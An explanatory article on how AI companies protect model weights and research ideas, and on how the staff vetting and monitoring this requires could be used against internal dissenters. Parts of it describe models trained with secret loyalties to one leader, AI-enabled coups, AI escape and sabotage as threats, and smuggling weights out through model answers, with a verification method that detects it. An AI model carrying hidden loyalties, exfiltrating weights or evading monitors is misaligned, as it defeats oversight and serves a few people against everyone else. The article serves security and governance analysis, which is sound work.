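# Model-weight security and its possible use against internal dissent at AI companies

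## Why protecting model weights means watching staff

Model-weight security is the part of information security that aims to protect trained AI models from theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they encode what the model has learned. Anyone who copies them and has the computers to run them can use the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable systems private, and security researchers have urged them to prepare for thieves who work for foreign states. Much of that advice covers which employees may access the weights, what the company should know about them and what records it should keep of their work. Company leaders could also use those records against internal dissent, for example to identify an employee who is about to report wrongdoing.

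### What a stolen copy is worth

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from a 2024 report by RAND, a nonprofit American research organization that interviewed 32 experts, most of them government security specialists or senior staff at AI companies. RAND prioritizes guarding the weights over other assets largely because they are expensive to produce. Training takes computing power, data and years of engineering, and the result sits in one set of files. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

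A thief avoids the cost of making the model but still needs its architecture (the layout of the network, which might be inferred from the weights) and computers to run it. In 2024, running a model cost an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would buy about 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are two years old and were rough even then, but running a model still costs far less than making one.

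The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can refuse requests, log them and close accounts, but it can't do any of this to someone running a stolen copy. Nobody can recall a leaked model, either. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

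Frontier weights ran to terabytes in 2024, which helps the defender because moving them off a network is easier to notice than moving a document. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take out of the company.

### Why the defence has to cover employees

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level (SL) to match each of them.

| Level | Attacker that the defences should stop |
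|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

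RAND is more cautious about SL5, the top of this scale. It says only that one could plausibly claim an SL5 system would stop such operations, and in 2024 it judged that no company could yet build one. Its experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

RAND's security levels do not address threats from employees until SL3, though RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a company at SL2. Each level includes everything below it, so a company that wants to stop states must first guard against its own staff. For this, RAND recommends an insider threat programme, a standing effort to find people who might misuse their access.

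RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. Most are technical, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and tampering with suppliers' code. Five work through people, and RAND groups them as "Human Intelligence": bribes and willing cooperation, extortion, planting a candidate in a job at the company, leverage over the organization itself, and access that the organization has approved. RAND points out that money spent against one kind of attack does not close a gap in another. A state that cannot get through the network can try to bribe or threaten someone inside the company.

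Companies also have reason to watch even honest staff, because an intruder using an engineer's stolen password looks like the engineer on the network. To tell the two apart, a company needs some idea of what the engineer normally does, on which machines and at what hours. It has to keep that record for everyone with access, since it cannot know in advance whose password will be stolen. According to RAND, measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders.

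The evidence for this is mostly expert judgement. RAND's interviewees generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort, but they differed widely on how feasible the human-intelligence attacks are. Only two of the 32 interviewees were specialists in insider threats. Many of the national security experts also said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so it is hard to check any estimate against a count of cases.

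### Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, with access to confidential details of the data centres where Google trains its models. From May 2022 to May 2023 he copied files to a personal cloud account. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors at his trial put the number above 500, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that the 2025 indictment put it above 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, a custom networking card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Prosecutors said that over the same period he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded one of his own. While he was in China promoting it, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

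Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. They later raised this to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan To Steal*. Economic espionage is the graver charge because it requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026, according to the department's press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

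In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions in that verdict, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The seven theft convictions stand. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to twelve months less a day, because he decided that the standard range of zero to six months understated the offence. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

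The case matters for weight security mainly because Ding used access that Google had given him. He kept using it for about a year. The badge trick suggests that he expected someone to check attendance records.

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder in a San Francisco conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. It was folded in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. On October 9, federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who worked at OpenAI as an engineer. He is charged with using or attempting to use a device to intercept oral communications, according to the FBI press release that The Tribune carried in *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder*. The allegations against him remain unproven. The maximum penalty is five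 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Justice Department release that The National quotes in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026).

Prosecutors have not charged him with trade-secret theft, economic espionage or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

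The government at first presented the case as a matter of national security. In October it told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative, as Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, and Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept him in jail as a flight risk. By late November, prosecutors said they had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. But they had also told the court they knew of no evidence that he had stolen trade secrets, engaged in espionage or worked for a foreign government. Tse then ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" at present, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

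Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. The court has set his trial for January 20, but the defence plans to ask for a delay. His first lawyer, William Pernik, told The National that the allegations "appear wholly out of character". He stressed that the charge concerned a recording statute and objected that his client's birthplace was not evidence of anything. David Rizk, who represented Alfozan in November, said that most if not all of the government's concerns would prove unfounded. In court filings, the defence has called Alfozan an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting.

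Nobody has alleged that either man took weights, and two cases are too few to show how often such things happen. They do show the kinds of evidence used to investigate an insider. OpenAI said it had used its own AI to identify the employee. The complaint cites security-camera footage of Alfozan near the room and questions he had asked a productivity tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where senior leaders were. It also cites prompts about building a hidden recorder, from a chatbot account that was associated with his wife and shared identifiers with his own. According to Antena 3, prosecutors later said in filings that he had asked OpenAI's Codex about the company's meetings with Saudi officials and had sought internal messages about them. After the discovery, somebody also installed a camera in the conference room, and prosecutors say it recorded him looking behind the television.

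Without the recorder, some of this evidence would be ambiguous. An employee who suspected that executives were misleading a government might also ask an internal tool who was meeting whom and what colleagues had written about it.

### From catching thieves to silencing critics

The worry about these powers of investigation is that leaders could direct them at such an employee. As an argument it has four steps:

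1. Security strong enough to stop a state's thieves needs detailed records about staff.
2. The company's leaders control those records.
3. A leader who planned a serious abuse, including a seizure of power, would need to keep employees from exposing it.
4. So the defence against theft could also protect the abuse.

No single published work seems to make this whole argument. RAND's analysis is about theft, but it supports the need for records. How detailed those records must be is a separate question. A log of who accessed the stored weights reveals much less about a person than a file of their messages does.

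Leaders' control of the records is an inference from the fact that security teams ordinarily answer to executives. RAND wants the security team at SL4 to have the power to put security ahead of other stakeholders' wishes. That power would help the team resist a product manager who wants to move faster, but it would not obviously help if the chief executive asked for an employee's file and called the request a security matter.

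The idea that company leaders might try to seize power comes from *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 through the research organization Forethought. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that taking and holding power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse, and that AI systems able to do their work would remove much of that check. It warns of AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities, and secret loyalties, where a model appears to serve its users while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. It includes the heads of AI companies among the people who could attempt a coup.

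Employees matter most in the case of secret loyalties. Someone has to put the hidden aim into the model, and colleagues who inspect training data or run tests may come across it. Any of them could then expose it to a regulator or a journalist, so keeping the loyalty secret depends on their silence. This is an inference from the Forethought account, and the dependence may not last. If AI systems come to do most of the research, fewer employees will know enough to expose anything, and a leader would have less reason to watch them.

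Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend strong information security. A foreign spy or a rogue engineer could plant a secret loyalty too, and guarding the weights and training systems well makes it harder for anyone to tamper with a model or use it in private. The four-step argument is therefore a poor case for weak security, which would leave open some of the routes to power it describes.

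Its conclusion is also only about what could happen. That conclusion would be much weaker if the records used to catch thieves were of little use against critics, or if leaders could find and remove critics just as easily without those records.

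## Protecting the weights and protecting research ideas

How much a company has to know about its employees depends partly on what it is protecting. Weights are stored in very large files that few people need to handle directly, so most of the controls on them apply to files, code and physical access. A research idea can be short enough to state in a sentence, so a company that wants to keep it secret has to know about what its employees say and write.

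RAND's tables show the level at which each control on the weights first appears. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, gives a more detailed plan for the top level. The task force is a nonprofit founded in 2025 that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but did not necessarily endorse it. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips. Its main use case is a company that is close to automating its own AI research and would get more value from running its best model internally than from selling access to it.

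### Fewer copies and fewer people

A company would start by finding out how many copies of the weights it has and where they are. At SL1, RAND asks for access controls on sensitive assets and a log of who used them. At SL2, the weights may be stored only on servers, not laptops, and the company monitors copies across its network. At SL3, it centralises storage and puts the weights on dedicated machines. Guarding one building does little if a forgotten copy is in another, and RAND treats centralised storage as a prerequisite for many other controls.

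An inventory of copies mostly describes machines, while the access log tracks people by recording which account opened which file and when. A researcher who never touches the stored weights barely appears in the log.

Next, the company cuts the number of people who can access the weights, which RAND considers critical at SL3. Most people who use a model can work without reading its weights. An engineer testing a model, for example, sends it prompts and looks at the answers, and software can handle that without letting anyone copy the weights. RAND therefore wants authorized users to work through interfaces that offer only simple forms of access and make copying hard.

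These interfaces record the name of each person who uses them and what that person asked for. How much the records reveal depends on what the company logs. RAND's SL3 also includes monitoring and blocking potentially malicious queries to the model, so even a company that protects only its weights may examine some of what people type. Prompts to an internal assistant, like those in the complaint against Alfozan, reveal far more about a person than attempts to copy the weights do.

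### Enclaves that run only signed code

At SL4, RAND recommends isolating weight storage from other systems. Thiergart and colleagues go further and propose doing all work on the most capable models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the systems that need direct access to the weights would sit in isolated areas called weight enclaves. These systems train, run and fine-tune the models (fine-tuning adjusts a model with further training) and study their internal workings. Each enclave would have to fit inside a single facility.

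Nothing runs in an enclave without prior approval. An engineer writes and tests a program outside, the company evaluates it, and someone signs it with a cryptographic key. The AI chips inside check the signature and run only signed programs. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclave, so nobody can log in and type commands. Researchers can still experiment quickly elsewhere on the network, in confined environments and without full human review.

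The hardware for this is not ready. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that commercial designs are not meant to stop physical attacks. Existing chips also lack a defence against what the draft calls composition attacks, where a thief combines several approved operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. Because security features take years to design into a chip, the draft recommends that companies approach manufacturers early.

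An enclave keeps a history of code that shows who wrote a program, who approved it and when it ran. Most programmers already work with such histories. The history contains no conversation apart from reviewers' comments.

The history could even protect employees from a dishonest leader. Someone who wanted to train a secret loyalty into a model would have to get the code for it through testing and signing, which would record the names of the people involved. This protection works only if leaders cannot sign their own code or edit the history.

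### Limits on outbound bandwidth

The most distinctive control on weights is a limit on how much data can leave. RAND introduces limits on output rate at SL4 and wants hardware to enforce them. Thiergart and colleagues make such a limit the last line of defence around an enclave, because it should still work if other measures fail and nobody notices the theft. This assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs the company needs to send out. Their draft gives no number for the limit and lists the right threshold as an open question.

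An illustrative calculation shows why size helps. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and stores each in two bytes. The file is then 2 terabytes. If the enclave can send out 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who captured the entire allowance would need

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per day = 200 days.

In practice the thief would have to share the allowance with legitimate traffic. If the thief used a tenth of it, the theft would take 2,000 days, more than five years. The thief could also compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, which would lose some quality but shrink the file to 500 gigabytes. Stealing that would take 50 days at the full allowance. A company would have to consider the compressed size when choosing its limit.

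Suppose an employee wants to send out a 50-kilobyte memo. It is 40 million times smaller than the weights and would cross the boundary in less than half a second. The daily allowance has room for 200,000 such memos. A limit on volume can therefore stop a thief, even an insider with valid credentials, without anyone examining what employees write.

The record measures how much data passes through a network connection. It need not include information about individual employees unless the company breaks the traffic down by user. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend more monitoring, including searches for steganography (data hidden inside innocent-looking files or messages). Those searches involve inspecting what people send, but the limit works without them.

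The limit of 10 gigabytes a day on data leaving the enclave would mainly hinder research and operations. The draft suggests staying under it by sending out only the final answers of a model that reasons at length, or by adding up results inside the enclave first. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted physical media. That could rule out training one model across several sites, or force the company to carry updates between them once a day, an idea the draft calls speculative. A company that serves millions of customers from the same systems could hardly operate within the limit. RAND acknowledges that commercial models are hard to isolate because they need to stay online.

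A limit on data volume also doesn't stop every way of copying a model. A rival can train its own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. At roughly four bytes per token, 10 gigabytes of text a day is about 2.5 billion tokens, which is plenty of training material. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect for this reason. Encryption keys are also so small that they could easily get past the limit, but a thief who has only the key still needs the encrypted weights.

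*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the limit more effective by checking the model's outputs. It considers an attacker who controls the server that runs a model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. A model normally picks each token partly at random. If the company fixes the random numbers beforehand, the same prompt should produce almost the same answer every time. A trusted machine can then rerun a sample of the prompts and flag answers the model was unlikely to have given. Small rounding differences between runs still let the attacker hide a little information. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to under 0.5 percent of what it would otherwise have been.

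That slows the attacker by a factor of more than 200. If the same factor applied to the illustrative model, and all outbound traffic consisted of model answers, 200 days would become about 110 years. It is uncertain whether the result holds for a model more than thirty times larger. The check requires the company to keep prompts and answers for a while, and employees will have written some of the prompts. But the check only compares tokens, so a machine can run it without anyone reading the text or knowing its subject.

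Developers say they already do some of this. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the release of Claude Opus 4. Its account, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, mentions more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorization for access to the weights and limits on bandwidth out of the systems that hold them. It gives the same reason for the bandwidth limits, which is the size of the weights. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until theft became very difficult, which suggests that they were not yet that low in 2025. Because this is a company's description of its own security, it is better evidence of what Anthropic intended than of how well the controls work.

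### Two people for each action and in each room

Under dual authorization, one person cannot carry out a sensitive action alone. RAND's rules for interacting with the weights first include approval by several people at SL3. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues lets each company decide which actions need dual authorization, with emphasis on operations that involve the protected models or their keys. One way to enforce the rule is to split a cryptographic secret between two people so that neither can use it alone. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian from the most heavily vetted tier of staff. The catalogue of federal security controls on which the draft builds also suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

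The resulting record contains only two names, an action and a time. The draft's reason for the rule is that a private company can find out only so much about its employees. Dual authorization therefore reduces the need for more intrusive vetting. If executives are not exempt, even a chief executive would need an accomplice to obtain a private copy of the weights.

Physical access is restricted on the same principle. RAND recommends guards at data centres and visitor logs from SL2, and sweeps for unauthorized devices from SL3. From SL4, it adds meticulous logging of all access and a ban on devices near the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also propose "Red Zones", which follow the building standards for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Anyone who is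 not a custodian must be escorted by one throughout, and the company logs everything that person does there.

These logs show who was in a room, with whom and for how long, so they would reveal an employee's working relationships in some detail. The draft also bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices from the rooms. This makes electronic recording of conversations less likely, but a colleague is always within earshot.

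The draft requires every point of access to the protected network to be inside a Red Zone, even at offices far from the data centre. Taken literally, this means that a researcher who used the network for daily work would need either the highest level of vetting or a permanent escort. A company would want to settle how the requirement applies before it starts building, because this determines whether a few custodians or most of the research staff work under the two-person rule.

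The building requirements depend on what the company wants to protect. Thiergart and colleagues distinguish a company that mainly wants to prevent theft of weights and keys from one that also wants to prevent sabotage, escape attempts by AI systems and theft of research ideas. The draft lists research that could help an adversary build a comparable model as a critical asset, but contains little about how to protect it.

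### Why ideas are harder to protect

A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), addresses that problem. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. One example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Others include methods for cleaning training data, improving a model after its main training, or running it with less computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

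A stolen research idea can't be run like stolen weights, and the thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it. But it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Anyone who had stolen it before publication could have made each of their later models much more useful. For a state with plenty of computing power, such an idea may be worth more than any single set of weights.

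Some insights fit in a few sentences, while others, such as a custom system for training models, might run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. People at their workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

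A bandwidth limit cannot protect a research idea, because the idea takes up no more space than the 50-kilobyte memo in the example and can leave in someone's head. The company also cannot keep the idea in an enclave, because researchers need it for their work. It ends up in code, documents, slides and chat messages, and people who remember it may later join a competitor.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, most of them carried over from RAND's work on weights. The six new ones include drawing people out in conversation, learning from former employees, looking over someone's shoulder, and watching or listening from inside or outside the building. The report's experts rated human intelligence as the highest-priority threat and stressed that employees often reveal information without meaning to, at conferences or over dinner.

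The evidence is again expert opinion, from 20 participants at a May 2025 workshop, half of them remote. Three had expertise in human-intelligence attacks but only one in AI research, so the workshop is weak evidence of how much the controls would hinder researchers.

### The five insight security levels

The report defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which cover the same classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. Each builds on the levels below it and on the corresponding protection for weights. The right-hand column of this table is an inference from the controls that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list.

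| Level | Main additions to protect ideas | What the company learns about staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private test versions of models; intrusion detection on important machines | Little beyond ordinary IT logs |
| ISL2 | Sharing on a need-to-know basis; secure channels; security training; exit procedures | Who is supposed to know what |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments; no personal devices for research; software that blocks leaks | Requests across compartments; departures from a person's usual behaviour; results of spot checks |
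| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment; traceable copies; soundproof rooms; rules on travel and publishing | Content of communications; meetings; travel; personal relationships |
| ISL5 | Separate staff and buildings for top compartments; no remote work; possibly on-site housing | Much of a person's movements and contacts outside work |

ISL1 and ISL2 are close to what a careful technology company does anyway. ISL2 also includes a channel for staff to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. From ISL3, the controls start to hinder research. Software tracks each user's normal behaviour and raises an alert when it changes, for example when someone suddenly opens far more files. Other software monitors the routes by which data could leave and blocks transfers that seem to contain protected material, which requires inspecting at least some of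 what employees send.

### How compartments work

Compartmentalization means dividing secrets into groups and giving each employee access only to the groups their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it the central principle of insight security. A thief who gets into one compartment learns only part of the company's methods, and fewer people know all of them.

They illustrate it with a fictional company that has found a cheaper way to train models. Dr. Chen, a researcher on a separate team that chooses training data, needs to know how the new method depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the full method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL2, the leader of the team that developed the method gives her only a summary, a decision based on judgement and custom.

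At ISL3 the two teams belong to formal compartments with code names, and their members sign a separate non-disclosure agreement for each. Someone cleared for the method writes a version for Dr. Chen that omits the sensitive details and sends it through a logged channel. Because nothing has passed between these two compartments before, the monitoring system raises an alert. At ISL4 two people have to approve the transfer. Dr. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her as its recipient, and her computer tracks every document she derives from it. At ISL5 she does not know who works on the method. Her request goes through administrators who are not cleared to understand it, a security officer reviews the answer, and two people hand it over on physical media.

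Once research is divided into compartments, a spy has to run a separate operation against each one. The controls also record who asks for access to what. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a pattern of requests across compartments is a warning sign, since someone collecting secrets for a foreign state would produce one. A safety researcher trying to work out what several projects add up to would produce the same pattern.

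A company's own coding assistant can reveal protected methods to people who aren't allowed to see them if it has access to the whole codebase. The company could give each compartment its own assistant, or restrict what the assistant can retrieve for each person. The company could also review what people ask the assistant, but that would mean collecting their questions.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced a form of compartmentalization called "information tenting", which limited who could know about sensitive algorithms and new products. During the development of its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was also in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared office space. The newspaper also described fingerprint scans for some rooms, offline systems for proprietary technology and a policy of blocking unapproved internet connections.

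The tent is a rule about speech. A company can enforce such a rule by telling people which colleagues are on the list and trusting them to check, which is roughly how ISL2 works. It can also search their messages for mentions of the project. Good compartments reduce the number of people who could leak a secret, and so the number whose messages the company might want to search, but they don't stop people who know the secret from talking about it.

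### The price of ISL4 and ISL5

At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add "insider-risk surveillance" for staff who handle critical insights. It combines building-entry logs with information on trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and both the content of communications and their metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when. A security team looks into significant departures from normal patterns.

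Protecting research ideas involves monitoring the content of messages, because a message that gives away an idea looks like any other until a person or software reads it. Weight theft can raise suspicion without anyone reading the content, since a very large transfer is suspicious whatever the file is called.

Other ISL4 controls affect employees' private lives. Employees must disclose relationships that could expose them to coercion or conflicts of interest, and get approval for foreign travel. The company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work, and searches bags at the exit. It gives different people slightly different versions of a secret so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Staff may not share insights through personal devices or unapproved apps, even encrypted ones, and the company monitors compliance. ISL5 also bans sharing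 insights in any conversation outside approved secure areas, including personal conversations.

It is unclear how much monitoring messages adds against a determined spy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe compartmentalization as the primary structural defence against sophisticated insiders at ISL4, and admit that spotting an employee planted by a foreign state remains difficult. Such a person can memorise an idea and repeat it in person, so that no company system ever carries the message. Reading messages seems more likely to catch people who are careless or don't expect anyone to look, who could easily include an employee writing to a colleague about a worry at work.

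A company that combines several weak signals may notice a spy it would miss by looking at any one of them. A spy still has to meet someone, travel somewhere or ask for things outside the job, and intelligence services make mistakes. But combining many kinds of records about the same person also makes the resulting file more useful for other purposes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge some of the drawbacks. They expect ISL4 and ISL5 to change how a company operates, and they expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for ideas than for weights, because the restrictions have to cover more of the working day. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields, which is hard under ISL5 because each person is kept in a single compartment. At that level the company cannot suspend the rules even when systems are down. Some of the measures may be impossible without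 government help.

Their experts disagreed about whether this was worth it, but most on both sides accepted that strong security was needed and that it would harm productivity, collaboration and organizational culture. If employees also stop raising objections because someone may be reading them, that is a further harm and is harder to measure.

### Choosing what to protect

A company can protect its weights and its research ideas at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that it might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. It would then isolate the weights, limit outbound traffic and require two people for sensitive actions, but rely on training, access lists and discretion to protect its research. This would give it strong protection against the theft of a finished model, and much less reason to read its employees' messages.

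The drawback is that a capable state could probably steal some of the ideas. The harm would depend on the idea. Some give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks before others find them or something better comes along. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that people also disagree about whether the spread of general improvements in AI is good or bad for society, and they take no position on which insights a company should keep secret. A method that made it much easier to build a weapon would be a stronger candidate for ISL4 than one that made a chatbot cheaper to run. If a company reserved that level for a handful of such ideas, it would need to watch only the people who knew them.

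Protecting only the weights still involves some monitoring of employees. RAND recommends an insider threat programme whether or not a company also guards its research ideas, and that programme can draw on personnel files and messages if the company lets it. But the controls that do most to stop a 2-terabyte file from leaving the company require very little access to what employees say to each other. Most of the case for reading employees' communications comes from the decision to keep ideas secret from states as well, so the choice of what to protect largely determines how much speech the company has to monitor.

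## Vetting and monitoring the people with access

Even a company that protects only its weights has to decide whom to trust with them. In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose a process much like government security clearances. The company would rank each job by the harm its holder could do, investigate the person who fills it and keep monitoring that person afterwards. The draft leaves many details, such as the criteria for passing the investigation and the thresholds that trigger an alert, to a separate document, the Sensitivity Levels (SenL) Framework.

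### From sensitivity level to rescreening

The company first gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, depending on its access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. The levels range from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for the custodians who handle the weights. The company reviews each position's level every year and whenever the duties change. In January 2026 a contributor to the framework, posting as luiscosio, likened it to "a practical clearance system for AI assets". In that account, the company also labels its assets, and the label on a set of weights or training data determines who can use it, what the company logs and whether a two-person rule applies.

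The March 2026 draft then asks staff at all five levels, including marketing staff at SenL-1, to complete a background disclosure called a "Private SF-86". It is modelled on the form people fill in to apply for a US security clearance. The government's form covers past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, mental health and police records, among other things. A private employer can't check the answers against intelligence files, so it has to rely on sources it may lawfully use.

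At SenL-4 and SenL-5 the company also interviews the candidate and people who know them, to judge character and reliability. A former manager's opinion that the candidate was difficult to work with is harder to dispute than an error in a credit record.

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, which comes to six and nine rescreenings over ten years. The levels differ much more in the depth of the checks and in what happens between them. At SenL-1 and SenL-2, the company periodically checks criminal records and audits accounts. At SenL-5, it intensively monitors what custodians do on the most restricted systems. A finding from monitoring or a move to a more sensitive job can also trigger an early rescreening.

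In principle, the heaviest monitoring applies to a few custodians. But if the company took the draft's rule on Red Zones literally, intensive monitoring would be a normal part of research on the protected network.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article about export controls, recommends a lighter vetting scheme for foreign employees. Most would need only a status check and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, would face a review of their ties to certain countries. Only the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something like a clearance investigation.

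This seems closer to the principle behind both schemes, that the burden should match the harm a person could do. It is hard to see how a marketing employee's old debts affect the safety of weights the employee can't reach. The company rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive job, and could ask for the full disclosure then. That would answer the best argument for a form at every level, which is that a spy could take a junior job and move up.

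Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but admit that private vetting is inherently limited. They leave open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, and whether the monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws. In California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, an employer that commissions an investigative report on someone must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy.

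### The insider threat programme

Screening assesses someone at one moment. The insider threat programme, control PM-12 in the draft, combines the results with what the company learns from day to day. The control comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency whose catalogue of security controls underlies the SL5 Standard. NIST describes how federal agencies run such programmes and suggests that other organizations can use the same methods. A senior official oversees the programme, and a team from several disciplines handles incidents. The programme monitors what individual employees do on their computers, obtains information from other offices, and analyses technical and nontechnical records together.

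Suppose an engineer's account starts opening research files at two in the morning. The security team can't tell from the computer logs alone whether the engineer is working to a deadline, has lost a password to an intruder or is collecting files before leaving for a competitor. Door records may show that the engineer was at home, and personnel records may show a resignation letter from the week before. The main argument for combining records, and a good one, is that without this extra information the team would either ignore the alert or treat an innocent person as a suspect.

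In the version by Thiergart and colleagues, the programme coordinates information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security. When signs of risk emerge, it can suspend a person's access or take other protective action without proof of wrongdoing, because waiting for proof could give a thief time to finish. The time available depends on the other defences. If a bandwidth limit means that stealing the weights takes months, the team usually has time to check an explanation before it acts. Suspension is also serious for the employee. If the network contains all of a researcher's work, losing access prevents them from doing their job or consulting documents that might support a complaint.

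### Disgruntlement as a warning sign

NIST considers human resources records especially important to an insider threat programme. It refers to "compelling evidence" that some types of insider crime often follow "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues, and suggests that these signs can help officials target their monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce this passage word for word, as they do with NIST's text throughout, but they do not discuss disgruntlement in their own guidance on the control.

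The worry about dissent depends heavily on this indicator, because an employee who objects to what the company is doing may well seem disgruntled and have conflicts with colleagues. If unhappiness at work is strong evidence that someone is planning a theft, a company could hardly avoid watching its unhappy employees, but if the evidence is weak, it could ignore this sign and lose little security.

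NIST cites no study in the passage and does not specify which types of crime it means. The claim is plausible for sabotage, since people who wreck their employer's systems in revenge presumably have a grievance. It is less obvious for theft, which money or ambition can motivate. Prosecutors said Linwei Ding negotiated for a better job and then founded a company, and the reported evidence against Abdulrahman Alfozan does not include a grievance against OpenAI. Two cases can't settle the matter, but people worried about insiders at AI companies now tend to cite these two.

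The link is also hard to study. Companies rarely report insider crimes because they fear for their reputations, and most jurisdictions don't require them to, so the known cases may be unusual. Colleagues often describe an offender's mood only after they know about the offence, when old complaints look more sinister. A good test would compare offenders with equally unhappy people at the same companies who stole nothing. Even if the link is real, theft is so rare that almost all disgruntled employees will be innocent. If a company watches disgruntled employees more closely than others, it will catch more of their offences, so its records will seem to confirm that the indicator works.

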